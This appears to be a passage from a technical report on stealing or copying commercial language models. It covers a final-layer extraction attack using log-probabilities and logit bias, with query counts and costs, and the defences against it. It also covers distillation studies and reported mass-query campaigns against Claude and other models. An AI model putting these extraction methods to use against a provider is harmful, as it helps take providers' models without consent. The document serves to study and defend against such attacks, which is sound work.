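Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial interface that returned the complete list of scores. But at the time, OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers change the scores with logit bias. Together, these features were enough to recover complete lists. OpenAI permitted tests on five of its models, and the researchers later deleted the data they collected.

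| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers recovered the final layers of only ada and babbage. With the best possible choice of **G**, the recovered weights typically differed from the real ones by 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, compared with about 0.02 for random weights in tests on open models.

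The attacks cost little but required many queries. Finding ada's width took up to 2 million queries, and recovering its final layer took up to 20 million. The researchers estimated that recovering the final layer of the GPT-3.5 models would take up to 400 million. The costs depend on 2024 prices and on options that OpenAI has since restricted, so they don't show what the same attack would cost today.

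This is the strongest evidence that a commercial interface can leak exact parameters, because the company that owned the models checked the results. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this one layer. But the width gives a rough idea of a model's total size, and they expected that knowing the final layer might help with other attacks.

### What share of the model this is

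The final layer has one row per token and one column per internal value, so its share of the model is

share = vocabulary × width / total parameters

| Model | Vocabulary | Width | Final layer | All parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 50,257 | 768 | 39 million | 124 million | 31% |
| LLaMA 7B | 32,000 | 4,096 | 131 million | 6.7 billion | 2% |
| LLaMA 65B | 32,000 | 8,192 | 262 million | 65 billion | 0.4% |

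The final layer's share of a model's parameters shrinks as models grow because doubling the width doubles the final layer but roughly quadruples each earlier layer, and larger models usually have more layers. A larger vocabulary raises the share. That is why gpt-oss-120b, with a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, still has 0.5% of its parameters in the final layer, although it is nearly twice the size of LLaMA 65B. A trillion-parameter model with the same vocabulary and a width of 8,000 would have about 0.16%.

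Even these figures slightly overstate the leak. For LLaMA 7B, the unknown matrix **G** has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or 17 million. Subtracting them from the 131 million weights in the final layer leaves 114 million independent values, or 1.7% of the model. For LLaMA 65B, the share falls from 0.4% to 0.3%.

The 31% for GPT-2 Small is therefore a poor guide to frontier models, and even that layer can't answer any questions by itself.

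### GPT-3.5 and the case for auditing

Finlayson and colleagues independently found the same leak and applied the method to GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $1,000. They first tested it on small open models with widths of 512 to 1,024, where the drop came exactly at each model's width. They then collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the drop came between 4,600 and 4,650.

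They nevertheless put the width at 4,096, for two reasons. Corrupted answers can only make the space look larger, so the measured value is an upper estimate. Developers also often choose powers of two, and 4,096 is the nearest one below the measured value. The first reason is sound, but the second is weaker because several models have widths that are not powers of two. OpenAI's babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, gpt-oss has 2,880, and two of the four LLaMA widths are 5,120 and 6,656. OpenAI has not published the true figure.

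The paper also suggests that GPT-3.5 Turbo used about 7 billion parameters per token, because most known models of width 4,096 have about that many. This estimate is even less certain, since it depends on the guessed width and assumes that OpenAI chose typical proportions. The paper acknowledges that a mixture of experts could have many more parameters in total.

Finlayson and colleagues see the leak mainly as a useful feature. The space that a model's scores occupy works as a signature, because even a little further training changes it. They compared one list of scores from a saved version of Pythia-70M, a small open model, with the spaces of that version and others, and it fit only the space of the version that had produced it.

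Customers could use such signatures to check whether a provider has changed a model without telling them. If the scores change but the space stays the same, the provider may have altered the model's hidden instructions or retrained only part of it. If the space changes too, the final layer has changed, as it would after full retraining. Signatures could also expose a company that sells an open model as its own in breach of the licence. But the company could avoid detection by training the model a little further, so a mismatch doesn't prove its innocence.

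Finlayson and colleagues conclude that these benefits outweigh the harm and that providers don't need to change their interfaces. They argue that a competitor can't improve its own model by knowing another model's width. That argument is convincing for the width and probably for the final layer, which contains little of the model. It is less convincing for the complete lists of scores, which customers need for an audit but could also use to train a student model. Finlayson and colleagues reply that such training was already a known threat and that their method only makes it more efficient.

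### Why recovery stopped at one layer

The final layer is unusual because it is purely linear and directly next to the output. The layer before it contains smooth nonlinear functions and normalisation, which rescales the internal state, so the scores are not simple combinations of that layer's weights. Carlini and colleagues write that, for this reason, they see no obvious way to extend their attack beyond the final layer.

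The methods for small networks get through several layers by starting from the input side, where the attacker can choose any numbers, but a language model's customer can only choose tokens. Neither approach therefore reaches the middle layers, which hold nearly all of a large model's parameters.

Even the final layer is only partly recovered as long as **G** is unknown. If a provider stores each weight in 4 or 8 bits, only a few values are allowed, and almost every wrong choice of **G** would produce weights that aren't among them. In principle, this could narrow down **G**, but finding the right one belongs to a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently in general, and Carlini and colleagues don't claim to have solved it. For models with residual connections, they prove that the scores alone can't determine **W** exactly.

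More recent theory studies the structure of the outputs rather than the parameters. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) arranges a model's scores in a much larger table. Each row stands for the beginning of a text, and each column for a possible continuation plus the token after it. For example, the cell in row "The weather today" and column "is very" + "cold" holds the score for "cold" after "The weather today is very". The paper finds that a table of low rank approximates this one well. The final layer doesn't guarantee this, because every continuation goes through the whole network again.

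*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) builds on this structure. It proves that an algorithm can efficiently learn to imitate a model of this kind from its scores and samples of its text. The result would be another model with similar outputs, which doesn't help anyone calculate the original weights. The proof assumes access to approximate scores for the whole vocabulary. "Efficiently" here describes how the effort grows with the size of the problem, so the method may still be impractical for a frontier model.

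### Restricting log-probabilities and logit bias

OpenAI had already removed one source of information in 2023, when it stopped returning log-probabilities for the tokens in the customer's prompt. After Carlini and colleagues reported the final-layer attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent it or make it more expensive. The 2024 papers discuss several possible restrictions, most of which would also make the interfaces less useful to honest customers.

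| Restriction | Effect on the attack | Cost to honest customers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Prevents it | They can no longer steer the model's choice of tokens |
| Replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens | Prevents it | They can ban a token but not make it more or less likely |
| Forbid using logit bias and log-probabilities together | Makes it about ten times as expensive | They have to choose between the two in each request |
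| Remove log-probabilities only | Makes it more expensive | They can't see how confident the model was |
| Add noise to the scores | Prevents it if there is enough noise | The scores become less useful |
| Limit the use of logit bias for each prompt | Can hide widths above a chosen value | The provider has to track prompts across all accounts, which puts privacy at risk |
| Change the final layer's design | Prevents it | Answers may become slower or more expensive |

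Removing logit bias is the most reliable change to the interface. In 2024 Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that could recover the complete scores without logit bias. But customers use it to keep unwanted words out of answers, force answers into a fixed format, and imitate some effects of further training. A list of banned tokens would fully preserve only the first use.

Removing log-probabilities while keeping logit bias is a weaker protection. For a model like GPT-3.5, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this would raise the cost of mapping the space of scores from $512 to $16,384. Carlini and colleagues found a better method that needed about 15 times as many queries per score as their best attack with log-probabilities. Either increase would discourage a casual attacker, but not a company that spends millions on training. Without log-probabilities, a complete list of scores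 takes about 800,000 requests, but only about 33,000 once the space is mapped, and whoever mapped it could publish the result for others to use. Withholding log-probabilities also removes a good source of training material for a student model.

A provider can change the model instead of restricting customers, but this is expensive. One proposal splits the final layer into two matrices with a nonlinear function between them, so that the scores no longer lie in a small space. The second matrix needs more columns than there are tokens in the vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens, that means more than 10 billion weights, several times as many as in an ordinary final layer. Other designs avoid the problem altogether, but the provider would have to train a new model.

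A less demanding alternative only disguises the model's width. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to the final layer of GPT-2 Small and fed them random noise, which made the model look 1,024 values wide instead of 768. The noise was small enough that the model's predictions barely changed. This would mislead a competitor trying to estimate the model's size.

Protecting the final layer alone hardly justifies taking a widely used option away from a frontier model's customers. That layer holds well under 1% of the parameters in the largest models, and nobody has shown how to use it to obtain the rest. A provider has a stronger reason to restrict the option if it wants to keep its model's size secret or fears that somebody will find a way to extract the next layer.

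OpenAI still documents both logit bias and log-probabilities for some of its models. The old attack may still be blocked, because a provider can offer both options but prevent customers from combining them in a revealing way. If the attack does work as before, the current limit of 20 log-probabilities, up from five, would reduce the number of requests almost fivefold.

A provider therefore has to test the options together on every model it still sells, including older ones, which are easy to overlook. The cheapest targets in 2024 were ada and babbage, two models that OpenAI was about to retire. Extracting their final layers cost $16 in total.

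## Estimating what a student model gains per query

A customer who only wants a model that behaves like a particular large language model can use distillation, which trains a different network on the original's answers. This doesn't require the original's middle layers, which no one has calculated from a large language model's answers. How much the new network gains depends as much on what it could already do as on the number of answers.

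### Learning from probabilities and from text

During training, the student predicts each token of a text, and the training program adjusts the student's weights to bring the prediction closer to a target. A developer who has the teacher's full probabilities minimises, at every position,

−Σ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*)

where *p*(*v*) is the teacher's probability for token *v*, *q*(*v*) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. A developer who has only the text knows which token the teacher picked, and minimises −log *q*(*v*) for that single token.

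In the headline example, the full probabilities show at once that the teacher gives "Sports" 1.39%. An ordinary answer contains only "Art", and a customer would have to send the same prompt about 72 times to see "Sports" once. Because the teacher picks tokens in proportion to *p*, the two quantities are equal on average over many answers. Training on text therefore moves the student towards the same behaviour as training on the full probabilities, but it takes more data.

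A company that distils its own model can train the student on the teacher's full output probabilities. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, note that an outsider usually can't, and doesn't know the teacher's architecture either. Some interfaces return 20 log-probabilities, which are a partial substitute. The test results below come from student models that learned from text rather than probabilities.

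### Why a trained student needs so little

A student that has already trained on trillions of tokens can predict most of the teacher's output. A token to which it already assigns high probability carries almost no information and hardly changes its weights. The formula for compressed text, H(*P*) + KL(*P* ‖ *Q*), applies here too, with the teacher as *P* and the student as *Q*. Training can reduce only the penalty KL(*P* ‖ *Q*), because the entropy H(*P*) comes from randomness in the teacher's output. The penalty is small from the start if the student already resembles the teacher.

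A student that starts with random weights would have to learn everything from the answers. The experiments with invented biographies suggest that a trillion-parameter teacher can hold 2 trillion bits of facts. If the teacher held that much, the facts alone would fill at least 740 billion tokens at 2.7 bits per token, or about 150 million answers of 5,000 tokens.

Actual datasets are far smaller. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes 804,745 examples, averaging 5,355 tokens each, that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to distil its reasoning model R1 into smaller open models. These 4.3 billion tokens would compress to about 1.5 GB at 2.7 bits per token, while R1's 671 billion parameters take up 671 GB at 8 bits each. The students still came close to R1 in mathematics, because the examples had to supply only what the students lacked.

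### The share of the gap closed

The share of the gap closed compares the student's gain with the teacher's original lead:

share = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces and answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. On the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME competition, the student solved 8 before training and 15 afterwards, while Gemini solved 18.

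(50.0 − 26.7) / (60.0 − 26.7) = 70%

When the researchers also kept the student from ending its reasoning too early, it solved 17 questions, closing 90% of the gap. That technique uses more computation on each answer but nothing from the teacher, so 70% is the fairer measure of what the student gained from the teacher. Each question accounts for ten percentage points in both figures.

The share is negative if training harms the student, and it exceeds 100% if the student overtakes the teacher. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes a small student that overtook R1 at classifying US Supreme Court opinions after training on R1's answers. The share also becomes unreliable when the teacher's lead is small, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. It measures accuracy rather than fidelity, so a student that closes the whole gap may still answer many questions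 differently from its teacher.

### The imitation models of 2023

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, several groups trained small open models on its answers, and some reported that their models nearly matched it. Vicuna's developers claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande and colleagues tested such claims by training their own imitation models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations.

In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, human raters judged about 70% of the imitations' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's, but the raters were mostly responding to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the student also used a list 13% of the time before training and 81% after. A second answer from ChatGPT itself was also a list 83% of the time, so training closed 97% of the gap between the student and ChatGPT on this measure.

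Training on the broad collection of conversations did not improve factual knowledge. On Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, a student with 13 billion parameters fell from 20 to 15 points after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31. Training the same student instead on only 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of the test raised its score from 20 to 27, which closed 64% of the gap with ChatGPT. Some of that gain may come from the format of the answers, since the test accepts only exact matches and the examples taught the student to answer in a few words.

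Gudibande and colleagues concluded that broad imitation would require either an enormous and varied dataset or a better student. Both became available within two years, at least for reasoning. Open models improved greatly, and some teachers began showing long reasoning traces, which contain much more of the work behind an answer.

### What the reasoning studies found

The table compares the 2023 results with those of three projects from 2025. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

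| Study and teacher | Examples | Student | Test | Before | After | Teacher | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gudibande and colleagues, ChatGPT | 6,000, targeted | LLaMA 13B | Natural Questions | 20 | 27 | 31 | 64% |
| Gudibande and colleagues, ChatGPT | about 87,000, broad | LLaMA 13B | Natural Questions | 20 | 15 | 31 | −45% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, Gemini | 1,000 | Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 70% |
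| Same questions, R1 | 1,000 | Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 56.7 | 79.8 | 56% |
| Same questions, R1 | 1,000 | Qwen2.5-32B | GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 63.6 | 71.5 | 65% |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, R1 | 804,745 (4.3 billion tokens) | Qwen 32B | AIME 2024 | about 26.7 | 72.6 | 79.8 | about 86% |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, R1 | 804,745 (4.3 billion tokens) | Qwen 32B | GPQA Diamond | about 49.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 | about 58% |
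| Guha and colleagues, QwQ-32B | 1.2 million | Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 69.0 | at most 100 | at least 63% |
| Guha and colleagues, QwQ-32B | 1.2 million | Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 53.7 | at most 100 | at least 38% |

The shares for DeepSeek's student are approximate because the starting scores are those of a close relative, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The shares in the last two rows are lower limits because no teacher can score above 100. The scores for R1's answers to the 1,000 questions come from Guha and colleagues. These scores appear to include the extra reasoning time that raised Gemini's student from 15 to 17 solved questions.

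With R1 as the teacher, training on 805 times as many examples added 16 points on AIME and nothing on GPQA Diamond. Most of the gain therefore came from the first thousand examples, at least for a student this capable.

But collecting a thousand examples can take far more than a thousand queries. Muennighoff and colleagues sent 59,029 questions to Gemini and picked their 1,000 examples from the results, so a provider that assumed one request per example would underestimate the traffic by a factor of 59. When they picked 1,000 at random, the student scored only 36.7 on AIME, closing only 30% of the gap. DeepSeek also filtered its data, generating several answers to each question and keeping only the correct ones.

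The length of the examples also matters. Guha and colleagues trained a student on 12,000 examples whose reasoning traces averaged 11,593 tokens, and it scored 34.0 on AIME and 84.0 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They then cut the passages in which the teacher reconsidered its work, leaving an average of 328 tokens. A student trained on the same number of these shortened examples scored 5.0 and 61.8, worse than before any training. The number of answers therefore means little without their length and content, especially since many providers now hide or summarise the reasoning.

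### What the next thousand answers add

Guha and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter student on datasets of different sizes, so their results show how the value of an answer changes as the dataset grows.

| Examples from QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 70.8 | 24.6 |
| 12,000 | 34.0 | 84.0 | 45.6 |
| 100,000 | 54.3 | 89.0 | 51.0 |
| 1.2 million | 69.0 | 90.0 | 53.7 |

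On AIME, the first 12,000 examples added 1.6 points per thousand. Between 12,000 and 100,000 examples, each additional thousand added an average of 0.23 points, and beyond 100,000 only 0.013. The gain per example therefore fell by a factor of more than 100. The average over the whole dataset was 0.045 points per thousand, which is far below the early gain and more than three times the gain beyond 100,000.

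Scores on the easier tests levelled off much earlier. About 70% of the total gain on MATH500 and GPQA Diamond came from the first 12,000 examples, compared with 35% on AIME. The researchers also changed some training settings as the datasets grew, so the number of examples may not account for the whole difference.

### The student, the teacher and scaling laws

The same dataset can greatly improve a large student model without improving a small one. Bespoke Labs had R1 answer about 17,000 questions and trained two Qwen models on the answers. The 32-billion-parameter student's AIME score rose from 26.7 to 63.3, according to Muennighoff and colleagues' comparison. The 7-billion-parameter student's score went from 15.0 to 14.3, according to Guha and colleagues.

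DeepSeek's students show the same pattern with a much larger dataset. After training on the same roughly 800,000 examples, the Qwen students with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 28.9, 55.5, 69.7 and 72.6 on AIME, respectively. Size isn't the only factor, since a 70-billion-parameter student from Meta's Llama series scored 70.0, lower than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student.

A model that scores higher on tests isn't always a better teacher. R1 outscored QwQ-32B on several tests, but Guha and colleagues' students learned more from QwQ-32B. Students trained on mathematics questions, for example, averaged 44.2 across eight tests with QwQ-32B's answers and 41.6 with R1's. On Muennighoff and colleagues' 1,000 questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model from Anthropic, was a weaker teacher than R1. Its student scored 40.0 on AIME and 51.5 on GPQA Diamond, while R1's scored 56.7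 and 63.6. A provider therefore can't tell from its model's test scores how much a student would learn from the model's answers.

Researchers have tried to express such relationships as scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size and training data. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), by Busbridge and colleagues, predicts the student's error from four quantities: the student's size, the number of tokens it trains on, the teacher's size and the teacher's own training data. The paper also gives a formula for the total computation:

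computation ≈ 3 · *F*(student) · *D* + *F*(teacher) · (*a* · *D* + *b* · 3 · *T*)

*F* is the computation a model needs to process one token, *D* is the number of tokens the student trains on, and *T* is the number the teacher trained on. The factor of 3 is there because training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it. The values *a* and *b*, between 0 and 1, determine how much of the teacher's computation to count. For a customer, *b* is zero, because someone else has already paid to train the teacher.

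R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter for each training token, that took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, so producing 4.3 billion tokens of answers and training a 32-billion-parameter student on them once takes about 1.1 × 10^21 operations, or a three-thousandth as much. Discarded answers and repeated training would raise this fraction, but it would remain far below 1%.

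The law in *Distillation Scaling Laws* can't be used to calculate how many queries a student needs to reach a given test score. It estimates how well the student predicts text, not how well it solves problems, and it covers training on the teacher's full scores, which customers don't get. The paper is therefore more useful to a company that distils its own models. The same is true of *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), which proposes that every student size has one best teacher size. The students in its experiments were made by removing parts of the teachers, which a customer can't do through a query interface.

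### Agent tasks

In 2026, open projects extended the method to agents, which work on a task over many steps. The student learns from trajectories instead of answers. A trajectory is the complete record of the teacher's commands and their results.

*Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) presents more than 200,000 trajectories of software work in nine programming languages, using the open models MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B as teachers. A student trained on them fixed 61.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software projects, and 36.8% in the harder SWE-bench Pro. These scores show that distillation can produce a capable software agent, but by themselves they don't show how much the student gained, since a recent open model may already fix many of these problems before the training.

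*Orchard* (2026) has datasets of a similar scale. MiniMax-M2.5 produced 54,118 trajectories on one collection of tasks and 23,463 on another, and it solved the task in 60% of them. The project published the failed trajectories too.

Trajectories also make the counts harder to compare. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), the teacher writes an analysis, a plan and some commands, a program runs the commands, and the teacher receives the output before its next turn. Each turn is a separate request to the interface. If each trajectory took 30 turns, 200,000 trajectories would require six million requests.

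That paper also uses the kind of design an estimate for agents would need. It compares four teachers, including Claude Opus 4.6, while keeping the tasks, students, training and final test the same. Differences between the students then reflect how useful each teacher's trajectories are for training, not just how many tasks the teacher can solve.

### Do the gains survive a second test?

AIME has only 30 questions, so chance has a large effect on its scores. Muennighoff and colleagues compared their student, which scored 50.0, with one trained on all 59,000 examples, which scored 53.3. Their 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better for the student trained on the larger set. The larger set may have helped, but by too little for this test to detect.

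Guha and colleagues later tested several published students again and averaged over repeated attempts at each question.

| Student | Examples | AIME 2024, developers' score | AIME 2024, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1-32B, without extra reasoning time | 1,000 | 50.0 | 35.0 |
| Sky-T1-32B | 17,000 | 43.3 | 30.7 |
| R1's Qwen 7B student | about 800,000 | 55.5 | 55.0 |

The two students with small datasets lost 13 to 15 points, while R1's student kept its score. If Gemini and the untrained student kept their original scores, Muennighoff and colleagues' student, at 35.0, would have closed 25% of the gap instead of 70%. Those two scores could also fall in the second test, because it sampled tokens at random, while the original test always took the most likely token. Still, a provider shouldn't treat 70% as an established result.

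Training data that contains the test questions would also inflate the gains. Guha and colleagues discarded every example that shared 13 consecutive tokens with a test question or closely resembled one. In a trial with 3,092 deliberately contaminated questions, this filter missed 12. They also set aside four tests until they had finished designing the dataset. The student improved from 8.0 to 53.3 on one of these, AIME 2025, and from 2.0 to 42.7 on another mathematics competition from the same year, so memorised questions can't explain most of the gain.

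The evidence for the 1,000-example dataset is more mixed. Its source material included AIME problems from 1983 to 2021, though the researchers removed overlaps with their tests. On AIME 2025, held after they published their work, the student trained on Gemini's answers scored 26.7, and the one trained on R1's answers to the same questions scored 60.0. Because the questions were the same, overlap with the test can't explain the difference. But removing overlaps from the dataset doesn't affect a student's original training data, which may include the older tests.

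### One skill or broad ability

Zhao and colleagues distinguish between copying a model's general abilities and copying a particular one. Their survey cites an attack by Carlini and colleagues as evidence that general copying works on commercial models, but that attack recovered a single layer and no abilities. The evidence for copying particular abilities is much better.

A narrow skill may take very few queries to copy. *JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested budgets of about 300 and 2,000 queries for copying the ability to grade other models' answers. The best student chose the better of two answers 87.0% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

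Reasoning transfers more widely than grading, because practice in one subject helps in others. Guha and colleagues trained a student on about 31,000 programming examples, and its score on GPQA Diamond rose from 24.6 to 47.3, almost as much as with science examples. But another set of programming examples raised it to only 36.7. Training on science alone lowered the score on a programming test from 36.2 to 21.8.

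Specialist knowledge hardly improved. After training on 1.2 million examples, the student's score on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam fell from 12.7 to 10.2. The 2023 experiments had found a similar divide between style and facts. Distillation copies much of the teacher's reasoning, which is more valuable than its style, but the student doesn't necessarily gain the teacher's knowledge as a result.

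### How much was already there

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that their student had already learned to reason from the vast amount of text in its original training, and that the 1,000 examples merely activated this ability. The student improved even though, by their grader's count, only 53.6% of the solutions in the dataset were correct, which offers some support for this explanation. Guha and colleagues also found that filtering out wrong answers didn't help. Although a wrong solution is a poor source of facts, it can still show how to work through a problem patiently and check the result.

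A student can also improve without a teacher. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without answers from R1 by using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training program rewards good answers.

| Qwen 32B | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Before (approximate) | 26.7 | 49.0 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 55.0 |
| Distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 |

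Distillation raised scores by 46 points on AIME and 13 on GPQA Diamond. Reinforcement learning alone achieved about 45% of that gain on both tests, so by this measure, access to R1 accounted for 26 of the points on AIME and 7 on GPQA Diamond. Access to R1 also saved a great deal of computation, since the reinforcement learning ran for more than 10,000 steps.

Even in that comparison, the student may have learned from other teachers. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages used to train DeepSeek's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and the same could be true of Qwen. DeepSeek therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, released before the first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3 on AIME, compared with 7.9 for Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, a version of the same model without DeepSeek's training. So at least part of the ability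 doesn't seem to depend on earlier reasoning traces.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states as settled that the 1,000-example result reveals an ability "latent in pretrained weights". But it relies on the same experiment, so it adds no independent evidence, and other results point to a real transfer from the teacher. If the examples only activated an ability the student already had in full, it should matter little who wrote them. Yet with the same 1,000 questions, the students of Claude, Gemini and R1 scored 51.5, 59.6 and 63.6 on GPQA Diamond. The 7-billion-parameter student also kept improving on AIME up to 1.2 million examples, long after it had seen what a reasoning trace looks like.

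Both explanations are probably partly right. A few thousand examples can teach a capable student to use abilities it already has, much as the smaller model in the ten-question protocol gained mostly by checking its own work. Harder problems and weaker students require many more. The provider loses little when a few answers bring out an ability the student already had, because another teacher or reinforcement learning could have done much the same. It loses more when the ability came from the teacher, but that copying also generates more traffic that the provider could notice.

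### From one skill to a whole model

Published results suggest that a student model needs between about a thousand and about a million answers to learn a single skill. For a narrow task with short answers, such as grading, a few hundred to a few thousand may be enough. A strong student needed 1,000 to 17,000 examples to improve substantially in competition mathematics, though the smallest of these datasets took 59,000 queries to assemble. A small student needed about 100,000 examples to achieve three-quarters of its eventual gain on AIME, and over a million for the rest. The largest public dataset for software agents has about 200,000 trajectories, which probably took millions of requests to collect.

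No public study gives a comparable number for a whole frontier model. Measuring the share of the gap closed requires a test, and no test covers everything such a model can do. Adding up the numbers for separate skills would give a total that is too high where skills overlap and too low where they interfere, because training in one subject can improve or damage another.

The teachers in these studies are also a poor guide to today's closed models. R1 and QwQ-32B are openly downloadable models from early 2025. They outperformed the students mostly in mathematics, programming and science, where answers are easy to check. The value of a current frontier model may lie more in specialist knowledge, judgement and tasks that take hours. The evidence that a student can copy these abilities is thin for some and discouraging for others. A provider could measure what a student gains from its model by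 distilling the model into an open student, recording the scores at each dataset size, and comparing them with those of a student that was never trained on the model's outputs.

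## Reading the reported distillation campaigns

The largest dataset in those experiments had 1.2 million examples. According to Anthropic, Chinese competitors have sent its models more than a hundred times as many requests, and three American security agencies have made similar accusations. Most of the numbers come from Anthropic, which can see its customers' accounts but also competes with the companies it accuses.

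### Anthropic's counts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on answers from its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) puts the total at over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges and Moonshot for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for over 150,000, less than 1% of the total.

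Anthropic attributes each campaign to a specific company with high confidence. It compared network addresses and the information attached to each request, and in some cases other companies had seen the same users on their own services. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched the Moonshot data to the public profiles of senior staff. It noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. These details make the attribution credible, but outsiders can't check it because the announcement only describes the records.

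Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives much larger counts. Each daily average is the total divided by the number of days in the period.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
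| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The five counts add up to about 190 million, though Anthropic doesn't give that total. The counts are a poor way to rank the companies because they cover such different periods. DeepSeek's total is a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily average was more than half of Alibaba's. DeepSeek also sent about 80 times as many requests in those two weeks as in the whole February count. Anthropic also accuses MiniMax and a seventh company, SenseTime, without giving a number for either.

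The split among companies is less certain than the total, because some of the accounts that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

### What an exchange is

An exchange seems to be one request and its answer, since Anthropic uses "requests" and "exchanges" interchangeably for Xiaomi's 400,000. The number of exchanges therefore measures traffic, much of which was not finished training examples.

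Moonshot forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and presented Claude's answers as coming from its Kimi models. Anthropic found that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but any it didn't save could not have been used to train Kimi. DeepSeek also forwarded customers' requests. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, so a single training example may have taken several exchanges to produce. Alibaba also had Claude help build its internal software for developing models, and several companies had Claude grade other models' answers, with grades that may be only a few tokens long.

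Agent tasks inflate the count further, because every turn is a separate request. If all 151 million of Alibaba's exchanges belonged to 30-turn trajectories, they would make up about five million trajectories. That is still 25 times as many as the largest public dataset for software agents contains.

The counts can also be too low. They include only what Anthropic detects on its own service, and a company can train on Claude's answers to other people's questions, which don't appear under the company's name.

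### OpenAI, Google and the security agencies

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In February 2026 it sent a memo to a US House committee accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the capabilities of American models, Taipei Times (2026) reported. That same month, Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. Google's number is less than a hundredth of Anthropic's, but Anthropic's is the total for three campaigns.

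The broadest accusations come from the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the September advisory. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and alleges that they have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The alleged targets include versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

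Five of these six companies also appear in Anthropic's September report, but the agencies may have drawn on the American companies' own records, so the overlap may not be independent confirmation. "Billions of tokens" is a modest description compared with Anthropic's figures. If an exchange averages only 1,000 tokens, the February count alone comes to 16 billion.

The agencies make a stronger claim than Anthropic about how much the answers helped these companies. They infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. The scale is evidence that the companies wanted the answers, but it doesn't measure how much their models improved.

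### Tokens and bytes

None of the published counts includes the length of the answers, so any conversion depends on an assumption. The table assumes 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per exchange and two bytes per token.

| Count | Exchanges | Tokens | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, one attack | 100,000 | 0.1 to 1 billion | 0.2 to 2 GB |
| Anthropic, February | 16 million | 16 to 160 billion | 32 to 320 GB |
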